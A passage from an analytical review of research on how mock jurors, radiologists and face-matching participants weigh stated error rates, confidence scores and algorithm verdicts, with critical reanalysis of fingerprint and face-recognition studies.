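| Match, stated simply (five wordings) | 4.38 | 63 percent |
| Match, with extra claims of certainty (six wordings) | 4.45 | 65 percent |
| Match, but someone else could have left the print | 3.50 | 49 percent |
| Inconclusive comparison | 3.03 | 38 percent |
| Exclusion of the defendant | 3.06 | 42 percent |

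One of the boosted versions, taken from a former FBI supervisor's testimony, gave the chance of two people sharing a fingerprint as 1 in 10 to the 86th power. It did not raise the ratings significantly. This is the right response by Thompson, Taroni and Aitken's formula, because the examiner's error rate limits the likelihood ratio of a match to a few hundred, however rare the print is. But about 93 percent of participants already believed that everyone's fingerprints are unique, which is a simpler and more likely reason for their response.

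Adding a single sentence admitting that the print could have come from someone else removed about 70 percent of the increase in guilt ratings that a simple match had produced. Garrett and Mitchell concluded that participants then gave the fingerprint no weight, because their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that had read no testimony (p = 0.072). That conclusion is too strong, because their ratings were still somewhat higher.

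In the second experiment, with 689 American participants, the print was on the robber's gun, because some people in the first had pointed out that the suspect might just have been a customer. In one version, the examiner played down the risk of error, saying that he had never made a mistake and that the chance of another source was "infinitesimal". In the other, he acknowledged the risk, saying that studies had found examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the defendant might not be the source. The average guilt rating was 5.41 when he played down the risk and 4.91 when he acknowledged it, compared with 3.30 without any fingerprint. Participants' average estimate of the probability that the defendant had left the print fell from 76 to 68 percent when he acknowledged the risk.

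By that measure, the admission removed about a quarter of the fingerprint's effect, far less than in the first experiment. The second experiment had no group in which the examiner testified without mentioning error, so the result compares admitting possible error with denying it. The paper's abstract reports that explaining the examiner's method reduced the admission's impact, but this interaction was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08).

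Neither admission included a number. A juror who had already considered that any match could in principle be wrong would have learned very little from either one. Participants may have assumed until then that examiners don't make mistakes, or they may have taken the remark as a hint about this particular print, reasonably assuming that a witness wouldn't mention the possibility of a mistaken match without some cause for doubt.

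The probabilities in the table are surprisingly low. An inconclusive comparison should tell a juror little, so the 38 percent in that group is a rough guide to what people believed without useful fingerprint evidence. Going from 38 to 63 percent raises the odds from about 0.6 to about 1.7, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3. The measured error rates support a ratio of several hundred. This calculation is crude because averages hide large differences between people and many respondents stay near the middle of any percentage scale. But if it is roughly right, these mock jurors gave a match far too little weight, and the admission of error moved them further from the correct answer.

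Studies disagree about whether a cross-examining lawyer can produce the same effect. In Garrett and Mitchell's second experiment, it made no significant difference whether the examiner made the admission in main testimony or under cross-examination. They contrasted this with a 2011 study of shoeprints by Jonathan Koehler, in which an expert's own admission of a risk of error made the testimony less persuasive but cross-examination about it did not. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* also found that cross-examination on the weaknesses of fingerprint evidence had no impact. What the expert concedes may matter more than who raises the subject, since the examiner in Garrett and Mitchell's experiment agreed that this particular identification could be wrong.

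### Whether the size of the rate matters

An examiner's admission that errors are possible can show that jurors listen when error is mentioned, but not that they would treat an error rate of 1 in 20 differently from 1 in 500. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions on the weight*, came closer to testing this by telling a nationally representative sample of American adults how an examiner had done on a proficiency test, with four levels from high to very low. The level affected how much weight people gave the examiner's opinion, and through it their judgements of guilt. People who heard nothing about proficiency gave the opinion about as much weight as people who heard that the examiner was highly proficient, so an examiner with a poor score has a good reason not to mention it.

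Mock jurors reacted the same way to an examiner who had declared false matches on the test as to one who had missed true matches, although false matches should lower trust in a reported match much more. Suppose one examiner misses 10 percent of true matches and wrongly declares a match in 0.2 percent of comparisons between different people. A match reported by this examiner has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.002, or 450. If another examiner never misses a true match but wrongly declares one in 10 percent of comparisons between different people, the ratio is 1 / 0.1, or 10. The jurors seem to have treated the test score as a general sign of competence rather than as a measure of how often a reported match is wrong.

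In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) had 897 people read about a trial for a convenience store robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The expert either declared an identification or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions included error rates for some participants but not others. Participants then voted on guilt.

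Among people who heard fingerprint evidence, hearing an error rate cut the odds of a guilty vote to about a third (odds ratio 0.32, p = 0.007). If 60 in 100 jurors would otherwise have convicted, about 32 would convict after hearing the error rate. Error rates had no such effect on people who heard the voice comparison. Garrett and colleagues suggested that jurors judge an error rate against what they already believe. Most people think fingerprints are very reliable, so an error rate lowers their confidence, but they already doubted the voice comparison.

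That explanation fits the 2019 result, in which participants assumed high proficiency when none was stated. But few participants convicted on the voice evidence even without a stated error rate, so the conviction rate had less room to fall. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with a fingerprint than with a voice. At that ratio, if 60 in 100 jurors convicted on a fingerprint, about 18 in 100 would convict on a voice.

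The error rates also made no difference when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, according to a summary of the study by Garrett and colleagues. Perhaps the likelihood ratio had already conveyed some doubt. But an error rate should reduce a ratio that reflects only the rarity of a pattern. If an expert puts the ratio at a million and examiners err 1 time in 500, the two figures together support a ratio of about 500. Jurors who receive both figures may not know that the error rate limits the ratio, and nobody can expect them to work out the formula themselves.

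*Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two experiments, each with about 1,400 people, in which an examiner testified about either a bitemark or a fingerprint on a robber's gun. Some participants heard that the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year on blind proficiency tests, in which examiners don't know which of their cases are tests. Others heard that the examiner had made six. Those who heard about six mistakes convicted less often, but 65 percent of them in the first experiment and 71 percent in the second still convicted. Whether that is too many convictions depends on how many tests the examiner took and how many of the six mistakes were false matches.

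Defence lawyers can also call their own expert. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested three kinds of rebuttal on 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. One expert explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints, another concluded that the print was too poor to use, and a third excluded the defendant as its source. All three changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, but the two who gave an opinion on the print itself had the largest effect. Jurors are right to give these opinions more weight, because a second examiner's opinion is new evidence about the print, while a general risk applies equally to every case. The effect also depended on whether a juror worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty.

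Across the jury studies, mock jurors usually react to stated error in fingerprint evidence, sometimes more than they should, which contradicts the claim that people ignore it. They seem much worse at using the details, such as which kind of error a rate refers to or how it combines with another number. All the participants judged hypothetical cases. Garrett and Mitchell's participants did not deliberate, hear lawyers argue or reach a verdict, and in a real trial other evidence could outweigh effects of this size.

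### Software that states its own reliability

A juror hears an error rate once, but someone working with a computer aid may see a statement of its reliability with every case. This can be a general accuracy figure or a level of confidence in the particular answer. Only the confidence level can help a person decide which answers to doubt.

General warnings have mostly been ineffective, as in Skitka's flight simulation, though her warnings contained no number. Students in her written scenarios used percentages sensibly, perhaps because they saw the figures at each choice and had no other task.

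People also compare a stated accuracy with what they see for themselves. In large online experiments reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, 2019), participants made predictions, saw a model's predictions and could then change their own. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected how often they switched to the model's answer, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on what they had observed.

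Judging a model by its observed performance is reasonable. If someone hears that a model is 90 percent accurate and then sees it get only 6 of 10 answers right, they have reason to be suspicious, because a model that accurate would do so badly only about 1 percent of the time. But observed performance gives little protection against rare errors. A system that errs 1 time in 500 will usually make no mistakes in its first hundred cases, so users can't distinguish it from a system that never errs.

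Bartlett and McCarley's 2019 paper, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, found that changing how an aid expressed its confidence did not make people rely on it more efficiently. As in their other work, people got less out of the aid than they could have, even though confidence in individual answers ought to be more useful than an overall error rate. The result suggests that people have more trouble combining the number with their own impression than reading it.

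Professionals also have difficulty using stated probabilities. In a 2023 study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an algorithm's estimated probabilities of disease for chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the algorithm's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its estimates as independent of their readings, although both came from the same image. As a result, the estimates did not consistently improve their diagnoses.

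Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, and the algorithm's result is 16 times as probable with the disease as without it. If the two sources are independent, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A radiologist who gives the algorithm half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and ends at even odds, or 50 percent. If the two sources overlap, as they did here, the right answer is below 80 percent, and underweighting the algorithm partly offsets the mistake of treating the sources as independent. That makes it hard to tell from the final answers alone whether someone relied on the algorithm too much or too little.

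In experiments from 2025, better displays of confidence had mixed results. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the clearest sign that stating doubt about a particular answer can work, at least in ordinary words.

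In *As Confidence Aligns*, Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements drifted towards the confidence an AI system displayed, and that the drift could persist after the system had gone. A display that reads "very sure" may therefore weaken the doubts that would have led someone to overrule the system. Telling people promptly whether each decision was right reduced the drift.

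### Why a stated rate may not change a decision

If jurors neglect base rates, stating a small error rate should increase convictions rather than leave them unchanged. A juror who commits the false positive fallacy on hearing "1 in 500" will conclude that the match is 99.8 percent certain, which most people would consider a reason to convict. Garrett, Crozier and Grady found that stating an error rate reduced convictions for fingerprints. The 2013 participants' estimates of 60 to 70 percent don't look like the fallacy either, though nobody had given them an error rate to misinterpret.

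A proper test of base-rate neglect would vary how the police found the defendant, which none of these jury studies did. Researchers could tell half the jurors that detectives already suspected the man, and the other half that a search of 50 million people had produced his name. Given the same match and error rate, the second group should be much less sure. In Garrett and Mitchell's first experiment, people who rated themselves as good with numbers gave fingerprint evidence slightly more weight than others did (a correlation of 0.14). The researchers had expected them to give it less weight because they would be more alert to uncertainty.

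People might instead accept the rate but think it describes someone else. The examiner in the 2013 experiment made this argument when he said that human error was always possible but that he had never made a mistake. He persuaded more people than the examiner who admitted that he might be wrong. Jurors also seem to attribute errors to individuals. In both of Crozier and colleagues' experiments, test results changed participants' opinions of the examiner but not of the discipline's methods.

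Examiners have some grounds for thinking that the overall error rate doesn't apply to them, since a handful of people made most of the false identifications in both the 2011 and the 2025 studies. An examiner who said so would usually have been right. But the few who were wrong had no obvious way of knowing it, and a court that hears the same claim from every examiner can't tell which ones are wrong.

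Examiners rarely find out that they have made a mistake, because the true answer in casework is usually unknown. Even with perfect feedback, an examiner would need about 1,500 comparisons of different people's prints without a false match to be 95 percent confident that their false match rate was below 1 in 500. A long career without a known error therefore feels like stronger evidence of accuracy than it is.

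If the only problem were that people haven't experienced failures, telling them about their mistakes should fix it. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence* (2025) reports an experiment that tested this with 347 undergraduates who had watched a short training video. In half the design, students followed the usual method, comparing a crime scene print with one suspect's print and never learning whether they were right. The other students compared it with four prints, three of them from people known to be innocent, and a message told them of their error whenever they picked one of those three.

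These students picked an innocent person's print in about half of their eight comparisons, so on average each saw about four messages saying they were wrong. They were still more overconfident in their matches than the students who got no feedback. A second experiment, with forensic science students, gave the same result. Feedback may still help, since choosing among four similar prints is harder than judging one, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. A programming error also gave the two groups of undergraduates slightly different instructions for rating their confidence. A fairer test would give feedback to half of the people doing the same task. In earlier research that the article cites, people who learned how they had done on five general knowledge questions were less overconfident on the next thirty.

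This may be partly because people reduce testimony to its gist. Garrett and Mitchell suggested that participants stored the examiner's evidence as either "match" or "no match", so further detail about its strength had little effect. This would explain why such different claims of certainty produced nearly the same ratings. It would also explain why an admission of error had such a strong effect in their first experiment, if it moved some people from "match" to "no match". People might then overlook a small error rate attached to a match but still take in a plain statement that the match could be wrong.

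The remaining explanation is that a small error rate often can't change a yes-or-no verdict, even when jurors reason correctly. If other evidence already puts the odds of guilt at 2 to 1, a match with a likelihood ratio of 500 raises them to 1,000 to 1. A juror who had believed fingerprints infallible would convict before hearing the error rate, and should still convict afterwards. In an experiment that recorded only verdicts, this juror would seem indifferent to the rate, even after understanding it perfectly. Experiments that also ask jurors to estimate probabilities can more easily detect changes in their beliefs.

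The error rate matters most when the case rests on a database search. Suppose a juror convicts at odds of 10 to 1 and believes that only one in a million comparisons of different people produces a false match. That juror would convict on a match alone if the odds beforehand were at least 1 to 100,000. At an error rate of 1 in 500, the odds beforehand would have to be at least 1 to 50, so correcting the juror's belief should change the verdict whenever the odds beforehand fall between those two values. The same correction may not change what an investigator does. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before the match, they are 1 to 2 after it, and a one-in-three chance of having found the right person is usually enough to justify further inquiries.

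## How an algorithm's verdict or score affects face matching

When a face search produces a lead, further inquiries normally begin with someone comparing the probe and the candidates by eye. People do this almost effortlessly with faces they know, but badly with strangers' faces. How accurately they match strangers' faces determines how much an algorithm's answer could improve their decisions and how many of its mistakes they could catch.

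### Comparing strangers' faces without help

In a 1999 experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people looking for a young man's face among ten clear photographs taken minutes apart made mistakes about 30 percent of the time. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested a task much closer to a real search in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used Cognitec software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. In half of the lists, they replaced the least similar face with an older passport photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces and showed no scores, so nobody could defer to the ranking. People had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was missing.

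Untrained people got 47.6 percent of the lists right. Passport staff who checked such lists about 60 times a day did no better, at 48.1 percent. Someone who answered "missing" every time would have scored 50 percent. In a NIST test on mugshots, the same software had put the right person among its first eight candidates about 90 percent of the time. White and colleagues suggested halving accuracy figures like this for software to estimate how well the software and its user perform together.

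Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their working day comparing faces, got 69.1 percent right. They chose a wrong face less often than the other groups, but when the applicant was in the list, they were just as likely as the others to answer "missing" by mistake. Their advantage may have come from training, natural ability or feedback from colleagues, and seven people are too few to separate these explanations. Years of service made no measurable difference in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Guidelines for training face examiners already existed, but White and colleagues noted that nobody had validated them and that some of the recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy.

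Practice may teach passport staff little because they rarely encounter a true match. White and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would encounter a fraudulent applicant about once every seven working days, and might never learn of the ones they missed.

Many leading algorithms now outperform all but the very best human observers at face matching, according to *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022). The paper cites a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues that compared algorithms with forensic examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. In Carragher and Hancock's own work, an algorithm from the University of Surrey correctly judged all 168 pairs in a test built from faces that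 people and older algorithms had found hard. Their participants averaged between 74 and 78 percent.

A newer comparison favoured algorithms over people just as strongly. For *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) assembled 160 pairs of men's faces to reflect London's ethnic mix. A research algorithm from Imperial College judged every pair correctly, while 30 people in a pilot test averaged 64 percent. However, the photographs came from modelling agencies and Polish media, and neither comparison shows how large the gap would be with a blurred still from a shop camera.

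### What a wrong label does

Researchers have mostly studied how algorithms influence people using a simpler task than reviewing a candidate list. They show participants two faces with a label such as "same" or "different", and participants decide whether the label is right. This resembles the work of a border officer who supervises automatic passport gates.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) told participants that the labels came from a face recognition system, though the researchers had assigned them. According to Carragher and Hancock, 60 percent of the labels were correct, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent read "unresolved". People were most accurate on correctly labelled pairs. The researchers varied which pairs had wrong labels, so the labels themselves must have influenced people. But participants never did the task without labels, so the experiment could not show whether the labels made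 them more or less accurate overall.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether the source of a match decision changes its influence. They asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw a decision attributed to a computer, some saw one attributed to a person, and others saw none. The decisions shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale, equally for both sources, even though the volunteers said they trusted human identifications less. This agrees with the 2026 experiment on real and synthetic faces by Pearson and colleagues, in which advice was about equally influential whether it was attributed to a person or a machine. In both experiments, people seem to have been influenced more by being given an answer than by its coming from a machine.

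The volunteers were equally good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones with and without labels, but the labels changed their criterion for calling a pair a match. Howard and colleagues took this as evidence that the labels had not made people pay less attention to the faces. That is a problem for the idea that people defer to algorithms to save effort, at least in a task where they have little else to do.

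A shift in criterion is not a mistake in itself, because a person with a trustworthy second opinion should need less evidence of their own. Suppose matches and non-matches are equally common, and the label's errors are independent of the person's. If the label is right in a share a of cases, the ideal response is to move the criterion towards the label by

shift = ln[a / (1 − a)] / d′,

where d′ is the person's own sensitivity. A person with a d′ of 1.67 should shift by 2.2 for a label that is right 97.6 percent of the time. For a label that is right half the time, the shift should be zero. The labels Howard and colleagues used were right half the time, so they deserved no weight. But the volunteers did not know this, and they may reasonably have assumed that an identification system works better than a coin toss.

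### Overruling a better judge

In each of five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, participants judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and then another 84 with a line reading "Computer says" followed by "same" or "different". Control groups saw the word "offline" instead. Because the Surrey algorithm made no mistakes on these faces, the researchers introduced errors by reversing its verdict on some pairs, usually those hardest for it to classify. They told participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

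| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6 percent | 75.5 percent | 83.5 percent |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6 percent | 76.2 percent | 86.6 percent |
| Good system, accuracy stated | 92.9 percent | 76.6 percent | 84.0 percent |
| Good system, accuracy not stated | 92.9 percent | 74.3 percent | 81.2 percent |
| Poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8 percent | 73.9 percent | 73.6 percent |
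| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8 percent | 76.0 percent | 75.0 percent |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5 percent | 75.3 percent | 82.9 percent |
| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5 percent | 76.5 percent | 83.1 percent |

The accurate systems always improved people's performance, but never to the level the system would have reached alone. In the first experiment, participants knew that the system was 97.6 percent accurate, yet those using it got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong on average. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so at least 12 of those errors came from overruling a correct verdict.

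Participants also followed the algorithm's verdict when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on matching pairs and 12 points on non-matching pairs, compared with the control group's results for the same faces. These figures rest on only four pairs of faces. Even so, the experiment found that the same people relied on the algorithm too little at some times and too much at others, and that relying on it too little caused far more of their errors.

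By the formula above, these participants should have shifted their criterion by about 2.2 towards each verdict. Their d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.34, which corresponds to a shift of only about 0.3. On this rough estimate, which treats everyone as an average participant, they gave the system about a seventh of the weight they should have. Mueller and colleagues cited a re-analysis in which people's use of the system matched some of the least efficient models of how two judges can combine their opinions.

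It is less surprising that nobody supervising the system outperformed it, because a person who is right three times in four can add little to a verdict that is right 49 times in 50, unless the system's errors happen to be ones that people spot easily. If the system's errors were independent of the users' errors, ideal users with the same ability would have reached about 97.7 percent accuracy, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point.

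Carragher and Hancock tested that possibility in their last experiment. One system made mistakes only on pairs that 89 to 99 percent of people had judged correctly without help. The researchers expected its users to catch these mistakes and outperform the system, but they did not. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the verdict was wrong, and users had no significant advantage over those whose system made mistakes only on hard pairs. This result is more worrying than the overall averages because catching obvious errors is the main reason for having a person check.

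The poor system did not measurably reduce people's accuracy, whether or not they knew how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock suggested that participants could sense its unreliability. They may be right, but the system's verdicts were correct 55 percent of the time, so they pushed people towards the correct answer slightly more often than away from it. If participants had followed this system as readily as the first group followed the accurate one, their average accuracy would have fallen by only a fraction of a percentage point, so the averages can't show whether they discounted its advice.

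Stating the accuracy made no significant difference for either system, which fits the earlier evidence that an overall accuracy figure does little to help people decide which answers to doubt.

### Whether trust helps

Researchers from the same group then tested whether trust explains who benefits from the system. They told 160 Americans that a simulated system was 95 percent accurate and showed them examples of it being right and wrong. Participants' average accuracy rose from 82.2 percent without the system to 91.3 percent with it, again below the system's accuracy alone.

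The 130 people who said they trusted the system to help them typically improved by 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 points for the 30 who did not. But the trusting group's accuracy fell more on the two pairs for which the system's verdict was wrong. Both groups got about 1.6 of these two pairs right without the system, while with it the trusting group averaged 1.06 and the distrustful group 1.33. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it uses only two pairs per person. Still, we would expect this pattern if trust makes people readier to accept the system's answers in general, without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

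Fifteen of the 160 people got every pair right with the system's help, including the two pairs on which it was wrong. They had also been somewhat better than average without it. Of the 37 people who exactly matched the system's 95 percent accuracy, only eight had accepted every verdict. Another eight had corrected both of its errors but wrongly overruled it on two other pairs.

Participants seem to have expected that they would not make full use of the system. They knew it was 95 percent accurate, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5 percent with its help.

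General attitudes to AI may matter less. Mueller and colleagues combined ten questions about trust in AI into one score, which had no clear relationship with how far people followed the system's answers. The two studies measured different things. Someone may have doubts about AI in society and still believe that a particular program compares faces better than they do.

### Scores and yes-or-no verdicts

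Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from adding a similarity score to a system's verdict. The group with scores improved by about ten percentage points and the group without them by eight, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. A score ought to help people decide when to overrule the system, because an answer close to the threshold is more likely to be wrong. But Carragher and Hancock had expected scores to make performance worse, by encouraging people to overrule correct verdicts close to the threshold.

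Mueller and colleagues studied scores under conditions closer to those at a border. Only 16 of their 160 pairs were mismatches. Earlier work had shown that people miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10 percent of pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when 50 percent were. Participants in Mueller's study judged each pair first without help and then with the output of the Imperial College algorithm. They answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". One group of 54 saw a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

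Both kinds of output improved people's sensitivity about equally. Nobody reached 100 percent accuracy, even though copying the algorithm would have achieved it and the researchers had told participants that the algorithm was over 99.9 percent accurate on similar tests.

People who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw scores, and so missed more of the mismatches. This was true even of their first answers to each pair, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's output. Mueller and colleagues explained that people had learned to expect matches from a long run of "match" verdicts, whereas those who saw scores could tell that some of the matches were weak. The tendency to answer "match" developed within the first 40 pairs in the verdict group and much more gradually in the score group.

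A third group of 111 people, who had no help from an algorithm, complicates this explanation. Their lean towards "match" did not differ significantly from the verdict group's, but it was stronger than the score group's. Scores may therefore have reduced a tendency that people develop anyway when nine pairs in ten match. The researchers recruited the groups for separate, consecutive experiments instead of assigning people to them at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to these results.

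The same mechanism might have the opposite effect in a police search. Most faces on a candidate list belong to the wrong person, so an operator who reviews hundreds of them may come to expect non-matches and start missing true matches.

Scores also affected people's confidence, which changed most when the score was far from the threshold and least when it was close. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for mismatches. In the verdict group, both correlations were near zero, so confidence rose as much for the algorithm's weakest results as for its strongest. This is good evidence that people can interpret a similarity score sensibly when researchers have explained the scale and the threshold. But the algorithm was right every time, so the experiment could not show whether scores help people catch its mistakes.

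Ng's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, examined whether scores help people calibrate their trust, or match it to what the system can do. A score might help by revealing when a particular result is weak. Ng showed people incorrect labels alongside dissimilarity scores, which rise as two faces become less alike. The scores neither helped people calibrate their trust nor affected their decisions. In a pilot study, however, people who saw such scores performed differently from people with no AI support, so scores can have some influence.

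The two results are compatible. People may use a score to decide how sure to be of an answer they already accept, but not as a reason to reject one. The format may also matter, since a higher dissimilarity score means a worse match, the opposite of what many people would expect.

### Random scores of 98, 90 and 84

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested scores in a task much more like a police search. They recruited 149 American adults online to act as face examiners. The probe was a real surveillance image of a robbery suspect. The researchers had searched the internet for similar images and found three men who looked like him, all presumably innocent.

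Each man's photograph appeared beside the probe with a "biometric confidence score" from 0 to 100, and the researchers explained that a higher score meant greater similarity according to the algorithm. The first man on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The researchers randomized the order of the men, so the scores were unrelated to the faces. Participants rated how similar each man looked to the robber, from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three as the robber or answered "none of them".

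| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5 percent |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8 percent |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6 percent |

The shares represent 38, 35 and 37 of the 110 people who chose someone. Participants rated a man as looking more like the robber when he had a higher score, but were no more likely to identify him.

Stewart and Kukucka predicted an effect on both measures. They reported that scores did not affect identifications, but still concluded that automation bias had impeded attempts to identify perpetrators. Their data do not support that conclusion, because police act on identifications, and participants were no more likely to choose an innocent man with a randomly assigned score of 98 than one with a score of 84.

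The ratings may not show that the scores changed how the faces looked to people. Participants had just read that the score measured similarity when they had to rate similarity themselves, so some may have treated the score as useful information and adjusted their ratings. When they had to name a robber, they may have relied on the faces instead.

If people had chosen the man they rated most similar, the man with 98 should have received nearly half of the identifications, given how far apart the average ratings were. This is a rough calculation that treats the ratings as independent bell curves with the reported spread. He actually received about a third, so the choice must have depended on something besides the ratings, or the people who chose someone must have rated the men differently from those who chose nobody.

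The null result is also imprecise. With 110 choices, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share choosing the man with a score of 98 is about 26 to 44 percent. The score could therefore have raised his share from a third to over 40 percent without being detected, although a very large effect is unlikely. In a second task, the same participants saw candidates with random biographical details instead of scores. The man with a record of similar crimes received 51.2 percent of the 84 identifications, though his average similarity rating was just 0.39 points higher than that of a man who had served in the Coast Guard. The irrelevant biographical details affected ratings less than the scores did, but affected identifications much more.

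That contrast doesn't establish that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. The candidates were White in the first task and Black in the second, and most participants were White. Stewart and Kukucka pointed out that people find faces of another race harder to compare, and that harder judgements may be more open to bias. Stories may also influence people more than numbers.

The score of 98 always came first, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of being first. People may have rated the first man generously because they had not yet seen the others. Position could also have hidden a real effect of the scores on identifications, for instance if people tended to choose the last face they saw.

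The study also had no group that saw the same men without scores. This may be the most important omission, because automation bias could make people more willing to choose somebody without affecting whom they choose. All three scores were high, and a participant could have taken any of them as a sign that the robber was probably on the list. About 74 percent of participants identified an innocent man in the task with scores, compared with 57 percent in the task with biographies. The scores, the different faces, or both may have contributed to that difference.

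The robber was never among the candidates, so the experiment could not show how scores affect people's ability to find the right person. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude everyone else, but kept them because so few participants would have remained. Inattention would tend to weaken any effect of the scores, so it could help explain the null result for identifications, though it did not prevent the effect on ratings.

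### Arguing from fingerprints to faces

Because there is so little direct evidence on face candidate lists, researchers often draw on evidence from fingerprints. Stewart and Kukucka reasoned that scores and case information could bias the users of face searches, as they have biased experts in other forensic fields. A fuller version of the argument is that if the two tasks have the same structure, people are equally susceptible in both, and face searches come with weaker training and safeguards, then undue deference should be at least as common with faces as with fingerprints.

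The first premise is largely true, because the person checking either kind of search faces close non-matches. White and colleagues found high error rates even on lists without the applicant, where the age of an old photograph could not explain the errors. They concluded that software searching millions of images finds more confusable look-alikes than researchers had picked by hand for earlier experiments. Their participants also did slightly better with non-White applicants (52.3 percent correct, against 48.1 percent for White ones), the reverse of the usual finding. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they tentatively suggested that the software had more people to search for close look-alikes of White applicants, because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are White.

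Face lists, however, can be much longer than fingerprint lists, sometimes with hundreds of candidates, and in a 2018 experiment by Heyer and colleagues both novices and professionals made more errors as lists grew. Faces also age and change expression, while the ridges on a finger keep their pattern. Most of the experiments on faces gave people a verdict on a single pair, which is a stronger claim than a place on a list.

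Susceptibility is the weakest part of the argument, mainly because the fingerprint evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, and an analogy with fingerprints cannot provide stronger evidence about faces. The results of the AFIS experiment by Dror and colleagues do not clearly establish that examiners more often declared a match with whichever print appeared first, although Stewart and Kukucka described the experiment as showing this.

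Another reason to expect users of face searches to be more open to influence is that comparing strangers' faces is very difficult. Irrelevant information has affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, and of incomplete bitemarks more than clear ones. Even professional face examiners have averaged error rates of around 30 percent in simulated searches, whereas fingerprint examiners in the 2025 test falsely declared a match in 0.2 percent of comparisons between different people. The tests are too different to compare directly, but people with little idea of the answer have more reason to look for help. In Carragher and Hancock's last experiment, verdicts changed people's accuracy most on the pairs they found hardest, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Sensible reliance would produce the same pattern, though, so greater influence on hard faces is not necessarily greater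 bias.

According to a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, usually have to qualify before they can testify in court. The gap in training is narrower in places like Britain, where trained operators review search results.

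It is less clear that more training would reduce deference. Training in face comparison has had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy, and skill at comparing faces differs from resistance to suggestion. Ng found that both face-matching professionals and novices performed worse when the AI gave incorrect advice. Both groups also trusted it less in those cases, so they may have sensed that something was wrong without fully acting on it.

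In a 2019 experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. In a 2009 fingerprint experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, specialists made far fewer errors than students and became more cautious about declaring a match. Stewart and Kukucka called the 2019 experiment the only study to compare experts' and novices' proneness to bias directly, but the 2009 experiment had also compared the two. Expertise may help in only some tasks, so it is risky to assume that face examiners will behave like fingerprint examiners.

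The premises are therefore good reason to expect more mistakes from users of face searches than from fingerprint examiners, but weaker reason to expect more automation bias. People who are bad at a task make many mistakes whether or not they defer to a machine. The passport officers, for example, made errors on half of their lists with no score or ranking to follow.

### When the algorithm is better than its checker

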